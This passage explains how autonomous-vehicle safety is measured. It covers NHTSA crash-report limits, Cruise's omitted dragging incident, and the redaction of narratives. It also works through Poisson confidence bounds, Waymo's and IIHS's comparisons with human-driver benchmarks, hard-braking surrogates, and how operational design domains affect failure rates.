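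The severity column records what someone has alleged. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board, and one of them later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the file classifies this event as a collision with a fixed object that caused a minor injury with hospitalisation. An analyst who relies only on the severity column would group it with a crash that sent someone to hospital by ambulance.

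The narratives describe different kinds of events that count equally in a crash total. Engadget mentions Tesla robotaxis that clipped the mirrors of other vehicles and one that hit a dog, which survived. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. A low-speed impact can follow clumsy manoeuvring in a car park or a response that avoided a far worse crash, and only the narrative can distinguish the two.

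Some reported crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had a passenger. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further Tesla reports, one of them formally classed as a remote-operator collision. An assessment of the robotaxi service's safety should include these crashes, since remote driving is part of the service, but an assessment of how well the software drives should exclude them, after checking whether the software had caused the situation that the operator was trying to resolve.

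### NHTSA's own list of limits

NHTSA publishes a long list of cautions with the data, several of which concern the lack of mileage. In 2026 commenters asked the agency to collect mileage, and it refused. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it argues that collecting mileage would change the programme's focus and add to its burden. The agency can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating.

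The argument about focus is reasonable, since the search for defects doesn't depend on mileage. The argument about burden is weaker, at least for automated driving systems (ADS). NHTSA estimates that all reporting under the order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year and costs about $2.4 million in labour. If each of the 67 companies it expects to file ADS reports spent two hours a month on mileage, the total hours would rise by about 8%. Companies that test in California already have to compile monthly mileage for the state. Mileage is harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because a carmaker would have to know how far its customers drove with the assistance switched on, and some cars don't transmit that.

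NHTSA also warns that one crash can appear several times in the data. If one company files an initial report and two updates, and a second company files its own report, a single crash takes up four rows. Each report has a version number and a "Same Incident ID" shared by reports of the same crash, so analysts can keep the latest version of each report and merge those with the same ID. The link can fail when a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. The third amendment reduced the problem by ending most duplicate reporting, so raw row counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable.

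Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the reports. Reports that don't identify the type of system go into a third file, which is easy to overlook.

For most crashes, NHTSA receives only the company's first account. The duty to report begins with an allegation, and a car may transmit that its air bags went off but not whether anyone was hurt. Only for crashes on the five-day track must the company file an update if it receives materially new information about certain fields, and it has no duty to seek that information. Those fields don't include the software version or whether the car was inside its operational design domain, so a company need not file an update just to correct either one, although the order includes a separate instruction to contact NHTSA about errors.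 NHTSA expects updates for 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of ADS reports on the five-day track.

Some commenters wanted independent verification of the crash reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares them with police reports, press coverage and complaints. Delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but auditing a sample afterwards wouldn't delay them.

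### Why Level 2 counts don't rank carmakers

Unequal access to vehicle data affects Level 2 crash reports most. A robotaxi company operates its own cars, which carry many sensors and usually send their recordings to the company. Private owners drive Level 2 cars, and the carmaker can report a crash only after it learns that the crash happened, that driver assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it, and that it had one of the listed consequences. A car with a good data link may send the carmaker the status of the air bags and the assistance within minutes. Without that link, the carmaker depends on the owner to report the crash and mention that the assistance was on.

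Ford did not learn promptly of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an investigation of the crashes by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the investigators called. Ford was then collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't set up that programme to transmit crash data or to meet the order's requirements.

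If carmakers can take weeks to learn of a death, they probably never learn of many less serious crashes, and how many they miss depends on their data links. Calculating crashes per car sold, or even per mile driven with the assistance on, would not correct this, because the crash count would still leave out the crashes they missed.

Consumer Reports proposes that a manufacturer able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to identify crashes and report them. NHTSA kept its definition of "notice", pointing out that it already includes information from any source and in any form. That doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about information that a company could collect but chooses not to. Under the present definition, a carmaker that collects less information has less to report. The proposal has drawbacks, since carmakers would have to transmit more data about their customers' driving,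 and older cars may lack the hardware. But it seems a modest demand for cars that already send usage data to the manufacturer.

NHTSA rejected a suggestion to drop the Level 2 reports, saying that they had informed numerous investigations. A crash in which a car steered into a stationary fire engine is worth investigating even if similar crashes went unreported.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

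The order depends on companies telling the truth about what they know. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

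By the next morning, Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. The report that Cruise filed with NHTSA that day described the collision but left out the dragging, and so did the update that followed within ten days. The dragging was the part of the event for which the software was most clearly responsible, because a human driver had caused the first impact but the software then moved the car again.

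The omission came to light because a video existed and officials shared information. California's DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage that ended when the car first stopped, and that another government agency told it about the rest. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it.

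In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to report its fleet size and mileage, which the general order doesn't require. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's Public Utilities Commission had also fined it $112,500. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its California permits was a much stronger sanction for dishonest reporting, because it took Cruise's cars off the road there. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

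Cruise could have filled in the form's other fields correctly and still misled NHTSA. The car had hit a pedestrian, the automation was on, and the victim had gone to hospital, but only the narrative had room for what happened after the car first stopped. More fields wouldn't necessarily have helped, because no one designing a form would have thought to ask whether the car drove on with a person underneath it. Routine access to the video from at least a sample of serious crashes would have helped.

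### What companies may withhold

The narrative is also one of the three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The company ticks a box and sends a letter explaining why the information qualifies. For the narrative, it must also bracket the specific passages it wants to withhold. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow and may reject them, but it keeps the passages out of the public file until its chief counsel decides.

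Tesla's robotaxi narratives became readable in May 2026, about ten months after a remote operator in Austin drove one of the cars into a fence. Until then, the public file showed a crash of an automated car, and readers had no way of knowing that a person had been driving it. NHTSA says that federal law also prevents it from sharing withheld passages with state governments, so a Texas official who wanted to know why robotaxis were hitting things in Austin had to ask Tesla or wait.

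Tesla said its redactions protected confidential business information. This is a serious argument for redacting the software version. If every crash report included a version number, competitors could see how often a company updates its software and which releases had problems, without paying for the testing. The operational design domain can show where a company does and doesn't yet trust its system. A company may also fear that readers will draw conclusions from a version number without knowing how many cars ran that version or how far they drove.

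The case for keeping the narrative confidential is much weaker. The fact that a car mounted a kerb and hit a fence is not a trade secret, and anyone nearby could have seen it. NHTSA refuses confidentiality for the other fields for a similar reason, because police reports and existing crash databases already make such information widely available. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the circumstances of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. The bracket system would allow companies to protect technical details and disclose the circumstances if they bracketed the name of a software module and left the description of the crash unbracketed.

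Redacting the software version makes it harder for outside researchers to link crashes to a particular release. Companies change the software of a whole fleet overnight, so a fault may exist for only a few weeks. If eight of ten similar crashes happened under one release, a researcher who knew the versions could spot the pattern and ask whether the next release had fixed the fault, but without them would see only ten crashes spread over a year. NHTSA can read the unredacted reports and look for such patterns itself, so redaction hinders the search for defects less than it hinders everyone else's ability to check that search.

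## Crash rates, human benchmarks and how many miles are enough

An analyst can calculate a fleet's crash rate from its crash reports and mileage. To show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, the analyst also needs enough miles to rule out chance and a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of people driving in comparable conditions. So far only Waymo has published enough data for outsiders to attempt this comparison on a large scale.

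### How much a count varies by chance

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of crashes over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. With a true rate of λ crashes per mile, the probability of exactly k crashes in n miles is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

The expected number of crashes is λn, and the standard deviation is √(λn). A fleet expected to have 100 crashes will usually have between 80 and 120, but one expected to have four can easily have one or seven.

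In practice the analyst knows the number of crashes, x, and wants the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. For counts above about 30, a 95% confidence interval is approximately

(x ± 1.96√x) / n

Smaller counts need exact confidence limits, which extend further above the estimated rate than below it. In 2025, Electrek compared seven Tesla robotaxi crashes with 250,000 miles of driving, which gives one crash per 36,000 miles, with an exact interval from one per 17,000 to one per 89,000. Even if every report and every mile is right, the data are consistent with crash rates that differ by a factor of five.

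The approximate formula fails when there are no crashes, because it gives an interval of zero width around a rate of zero. The analyst can instead find the highest crash rate that is reasonably consistent with a record of no crashes. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the probability of no crashes in n miles is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn reaches 3.0, so the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n.

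Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, analysed Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel and found no reported injuries. That puts the upper limit at three injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current human benchmarks are 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A million miles without an injury crash would therefore be good evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers in San Francisco, but weak evidence in Phoenix, where a fleet no better than human drivers would achieve it about one time in seven.

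The assumption that crashes are independent may not hold, since all the cars in a fleet run the same software. If a bad update causes a dozen similar crashes in a week, the count will vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, and the calculated interval will be too narrow.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3.0 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

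One death during testing raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles, and two raise it to 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes even more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The relative margin of error is 1.96/√x, where x is the number of deaths, so reaching 20% takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove by test driving alone, before selling the cars, that the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers.

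That conclusion was about testing before release, and commercial fleets have since grown. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's 275 million. But RAND's figure applies only if those miles are free of deaths, whoever is at fault, and Waymo does not list deaths separately. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The RAND benchmark is also a national average for all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, so it isn't the right comparison for cars on city streets in Phoenix or Atlanta.

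### Why injury crashes give an answer sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's data, the zero-event bound requires about 4 million miles, compared with 275 million for deaths. For reported crashes of any kind, at 190 per 100 million miles, it requires 1.6 million miles.

Any real fleet will have an injury crash within 4 million miles, but a large enough difference from human drivers still shows up quickly. In Waymo's overall human benchmark, drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or an average of 7.5 over 2 million miles. A fleet with 80% fewer would average 1.5 over the same distance and have about a four-in-five chance of having two or fewer. Human drivers would do that well only 2% of the time. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would need roughly 690 million miles for an equally clear result.

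In an example from Waymo, 34 air-bag crashes in 71.1 million miles amounted to a 71% reduction from the human benchmark. The interval around that estimate hardly changed whether the benchmark rested on 100 million miles or many billions, because almost all the uncertainty came from the count of 34 crashes. Waymo uses this example to answer the objection, sometimes raised, that a few hundred million miles are negligible beside the trillions Americans drive each year.

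### What the comparisons found

Waymo's researchers have published their results in stages. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles. The version a journal published in 2024 reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers have, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). One version of the abstract gives 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, while the version on Waymo's research site gives 0.41. Over 7.14 million miles, that is a difference of only one or two crashes, so the early results were sensitive to how single events were classified.

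The same group's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and broke the results down into eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries also fell significantly.

Waymo applies the methods of these peer-reviewed papers to its regular data releases, though the releases aren't peer reviewed. In the latest release, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers over the same distance. It had seven pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

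Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because an insurer pays a liability claim only when its customer may owe somebody money. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million driverless miles up to July 2024. NBC Bay Area reported nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 that human drivers would probably have had. A claim isn't proof of fault, and Waymo's head of risk and insurance called claims "not a perfect metric" for responsibility.

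An earlier Swiss Re study of 3.8 million miles found no bodily injury claims, and Waymo still says that its cars "completely eliminated" them over that distance. But human drivers would have had only about four claims over the same distance at the later study's benchmark rate. The true claim rate for Waymo's cars could therefore have been as high as three-quarters of the human rate, by the zero-event bound. The later study is much stronger evidence, even though it found two claims.

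The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh and colleagues used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

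| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Fleet | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
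| Swiss Re, 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |
| IIHS, about 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

The counts for Waymo are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the human figure in the last row is calculated from the IIHS rate. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on the fleet's count, with the benchmark taken as known. They reflect chance variation in that count but not errors in the benchmark, which could easily matter more.

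### How to build a human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every minor collision, so an analyst has to find a kind of crash that is recorded for both human drivers and automated cars. The federal order requires Waymo to report very minor contacts. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Police databases contain few crashes like that, so Waymo compares only more serious outcomes, such as injuries and air-bag deployments. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles.

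IIHS researchers instead read the narratives and kept only the crashes they judged a person would normally have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Jang had a language model apply a written standard to the same kind of reports and got 26.8%, compared with IIHS's unrounded 21.6%. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo would have had about 79 police-reportable crashes instead of 64, and the reduction would shrink from 68% to 61%.

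NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human drivers' crashes with injuries also go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by almost half. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with air bag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those also go unreported, the published figures understate Waymo's reductions in them.

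The unit of counting matters even more. A crash between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and the total mileage includes the miles driven by both. A fleet's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash figure as the benchmark makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

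The next table shows how these choices affect Waymo's result for injury crashes. The third and fourth rows assume 1.8 vehicles per crash, the average for all police-reported crashes.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.09 | 68% |
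| Both changes | 1.42 | 53% |

Counting crashes instead of vehicles is an error, but the size of the reporting correction is debatable. Waymo still has a lower crash rate than the human benchmark in every row.

Location can change the human benchmark substantially. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers instead of San Francisco drivers would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 66%. Waymo takes its human data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

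The human benchmark can't account for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's cars are safer than the comparison suggests. If they do a smaller share, the benchmark is too high and makes them look safer than they are.

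### Objections to the Waymo results

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company profits from a good result. But Waymo bases its counts on federal crash reports and publishes the report numbers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. IIHS, working separately, found 81% fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's 82%. The two have some connection, since Waymo quotes the institute's research chief among its "safety research partners", but the insurers that fund IIHS have little reason to play down crashes they would have to pay for.

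IIHS still depended on Waymo for the crash reports and for the published mileage it needed to calculate a rate, but small errors in either would not change the conclusion. For its injury rate to equal the human one, Waymo would have to be hiding more than 800 injury crashes or overstating its mileage more than fivefold. Hiding that many crashes seems unlikely, given that Cruise failed to keep a single dragging incident secret for a month.

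Another complaint is that the roads are easy. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Using a benchmark from human drivers in the same areas addresses much of this, but it can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and Waymo doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate result. The advantage also varies between the cities IIHS studied. Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in one of the other cities.

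The objection that there are too few miles is valid for deaths. Waymo points to a simulation in which its software replaced human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulated results have the same weaknesses as replayed takeovers. The serious-injury figures are better evidence, though they rest on three crashes. Waymo earlier reported a 92% reduction in that category after about 170 million miles, and in June 2026 it reported 94% after 220 million. Each release includes all the miles from the one before, so these figures are not independent confirmations.

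The same overlap makes the effects of software changes hard to detect. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini notes that the RAND argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo changes its software regularly and pools the data from all releases. It argues that safety researchers commonly group different versions of a technology and that smaller groups would give less certain results.

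Pooling can hide a recent rise in the crash rate, though. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If its injury crash rate had doubled in that period, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. The doubling would be obvious in the quarter's own data, with about 69 injury crashes instead of 34. Outsiders can check each quarter separately because Waymo publishes the dates of its crashes and keeps its earlier data available. Those checks would be a more useful warning than the cumulative percentage.

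Waymo's headline figures also include crashes regardless of fault, because the human benchmark does too. This may seem unfair to Waymo, since other drivers often run into its cars. Jang used quasi-induced exposure, which treats the number of times a vehicle is hit as a measure of how much it is on the road. For human drivers as a group, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end crashes is 1, because each crash has one of each. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121, meaning they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit.

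Needless braking could also make that ratio look better by causing other vehicles to hit Waymo cars from behind. But IIHS found that, per mile, other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, and Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Needless braking may still cause some crashes, but not enough to raise Waymo's overall rate of rear-end crashes above that of human drivers.

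Robotaxis often travel empty, which makes their crashes look milder because there is nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes above a severity threshold, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless share to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in crashes that deploy an air bag is just as large as the reduction in injuries. This makes the air-bag figure the safest of the three to rely on.

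The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, only slightly smaller than against all vehicles, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's.

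### What outsiders can say about other operators

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but it had no mileage for either. At the human crash rate IIHS used for Waymo's cities, drivers would have ten such crashes in about 2.5 million miles, so Zoox's cars crashed less often than human drivers would have only if they drove further than that. Even with the mileage, an analyst would have to separate the driverless trips from those with a safety driver.

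Cruise reported some mileage to California before it closed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, using about a million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars crashed at a higher rate than Waymo's. Cars with a safety driver on board crashed at about the same rate as human drivers.

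Tesla's robotaxi crash count combines monitored and driverless trips but its published mileage does not, so the figures don't yet allow a fair comparison. Tesla has been making claims about driver assistance in private cars for longer. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that police records don't show whether the assistance was on, so researchers have to rely on the rates that the manufacturer chooses to publish. Differences in roads, vehicle age and the definition of a crash affect any comparison of those rates with national averages.

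Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators, 828 of them from years with matching human data, and used a language model to classify the narratives. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The ranges depend on how serious a crash had to be to count. Classification errors can't easily explain the low single-vehicle share, because the model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle.

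The share of crashes that falls into each type doesn't measure overall safety. If an operator's cars had twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers, its shares would still match the human ones. Tows in the federal data can also distort comparisons of shares. Tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 of the crashes and the other vehicle in 159, largely because fleets tow cars that can't resume driving themselves even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to be 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

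Operators also describe driverless trips differently on the federal form. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only reports with "none" gets 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's, and may mistake a finding about Waymo for one about the industry.

### Hard braking and other early signs

A new operator, or an existing one with new software, can't wait for 100 injury crashes to find out whether its cars are safe, so it needs to measure something more frequent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) proposed minor collisions, because they are much more common than serious ones and so give a statistical answer in fewer miles. Waymo considered its 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board enough to detect moderate to large changes in the rate of minor collisions. Some of those collisions happened only in simulations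 of what would have followed if a human hadn't taken over, so the measure depended partly on the quality of the simulations.

Hard braking is even more frequent, so its rate can be measured precisely in less time, but the measure is useful only if it rises and falls with crashes. If hard braking drops from 1,000 events to 500 over the same distance after a software release, the cars may have learned to slow down earlier, in which case crashes should fall as well. The same drop could also occur because the cars have become worse at noticing pedestrians, and then crashes will rise.

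Waymo's data suggest that the number of minor events per serious one can also differ between drivers. Its human benchmark has one serious-injury crash for every 18 crashes with any injury. Waymo's cars have one for every 61, although with only three serious crashes the true figure could be as low as 21. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. The same method could greatly underestimate serious crashes for a system whose rare failures happened at high speed.

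To validate hard braking as a stand-in for crashes, researchers would need braking and crash rates for many software releases or operators, measured with the same braking threshold on comparable roads. They could estimate the relationship from some of these releases or operators and test whether it predicts the crash rates of the rest. A release with only ten crashes would be of little use by itself, because its true crash rate could be anywhere from about half to almost double the observed one, so researchers would have to pool many releases or wait for large fleets.

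They would also have to repeat the test after any major change in how the software drives, since the old relationship may no longer hold. The relationship could also break down once companies know that others are watching the number. Engineers can reduce hard braking by making the car keep a larger distance, which is safer, but they can also limit how hard it brakes, which may not make it safer. California's new braking reports could eventually supply some of the data for such a test if companies also disclose how many miles they drive on the faster roads the reports cover.

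## Defining the operating conditions in which a failure rate holds

Crash rates and hard-braking rates both depend on where and when a fleet drives, so researchers compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same counties. Anyone applying a rate elsewhere needs to know the conditions under which it was measured. For self-driving cars, the usual starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), a term from J3016, the SAE standard that also defines the levels of automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's national standards body, repeats SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

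*OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the industry standards association ASAM, contrasts a slow shuttle that might run on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that might work only on four-lane divided roads in dry weather. A failure rate for one would be of little use to someone buying the other.

### Writing a domain down

The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), lists attributes for describing operating conditions, sorted into three top-level groups. BSI withdrew it in March 2025, but the draft international standard ISO 34503 uses the same three groups.

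| Group | What it covers | Examples of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, road works, surface damage | Lane width in metres, radius of curves |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, light, data connections | Rain in mm/h; day means above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux |
| Dynamic elements | Density and type of traffic, emergency vehicles, animals, the car itself | The car's own top speed |

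The developer, or a customer such as a city council, fills in the limits. Khastgir includes a specification for an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. In shortened form, it allows:

- spaces that vehicles share with pedestrians, but no public roads
- paved surfaces with cracks, but no potholes, ruts, ice or floods
- wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h
- light or moderate snow
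- day and night
- pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, animals, and traffic without motors

Some limits depend on each other. For example, a developer might allow motorways only in dry weather, which a checklist with a yes or no for each attribute can't express. Broad terms also commit the developer to everything they cover. A specification that allows rain without a limit allows a cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h, so if the car can handle only light rain, the specification needs to set a limit of 2.5 mm/h.

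Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Rain intensity varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the developer must state the period and area used to average it. Suppose a car in the park trial crashed during a one-minute burst of 30 mm/h, in an hour that averaged 8 mm/h. The crash would be inside the domain by the hourly average but outside it by the one-minute average. An analyst calculating a crash rate for driving inside the domain has to use the same average for the crashes and the miles.

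### At the edge of the domain

A car in service will sometimes meet conditions outside its ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, states that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen where a car operates. The car therefore has to compare current conditions with its limits as it drives and detect an approaching limit early enough to respond.

When the conditions a self-driving car was designed for no longer hold, it has three options. It can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the car stopped in a stable position. It can continue with reduced capabilities. If it is a Level 3 car, it can also ask the driver to take over. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to demonstrate that a car drives safely inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. ISO's draft also calls for tests outside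 the domain, for example to check that the system can't be switched on there.

A safe response at the limit of a system's operating conditions can still count as a failure. For example, a driverless car that stops in a travel lane because of heavy rain may add to California's count of immobilizations.

A passenger would want the failure rate to include a crash that happened while the system was driving in rain above the limit set by its operational design domain (ODD), because the system had failed either to detect the rain or to respond to it. A company might also be tempted to leave out this and other crashes outside the ODD. An analyst can calculate the rate with and without them if the company hasn't withheld the ODD field in its federal crash reports.

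### Same system, different rates

An ODD sets the limits of use but doesn't specify how often each condition occurs within them. Two fleets with identical cars and identical ODDs can therefore have different failure rates. If w₁ is the share of use in the first condition and r₁ is the failure rate there, and so on for the other conditions, the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The shares add up to 1. For example, a fleet might have 1 event per million miles on arterials (main roads) by day and 5 per million on downtown streets at night.

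| Daytime arterials | Downtown at night | Calculation | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 | 3.0 |

The rate more than doubles without any change to the system, just as disengagement rates vary with the share of city driving.

Test results depend on the mix of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy would be 90.7%.

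Either tester could have calculated that figure by reweighting, which means multiplying the result for each condition by its share of real use instead of its share of the test, then adding the products. The same method works for the fleet. Suppose it drove 9 million miles on daytime arterials with 9 events and 1 million miles downtown at night with 5. Before the company changes its service, an analyst can estimate the rate for an even mix as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or 3.0 events per million miles.

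Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, however. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error is about 0.4 for the original rate of 1.4 and about 1.1 for the reweighted rate, because most of the reweighted rate depends on only five events. Driving 2.3 million miles in the even mix would have given as precise an estimate as reweighting the 10 million miles did.

The method also assumes that the rate within each condition will be the same in the new setting. Suppose 80% of the downtown night miles were on dry roads, with 3 events per million miles, and 20% were on wet roads, with 13 per million. The average rate would be 5 per million. In a city where half of such miles are on wet roads, the same two rates would average 8.

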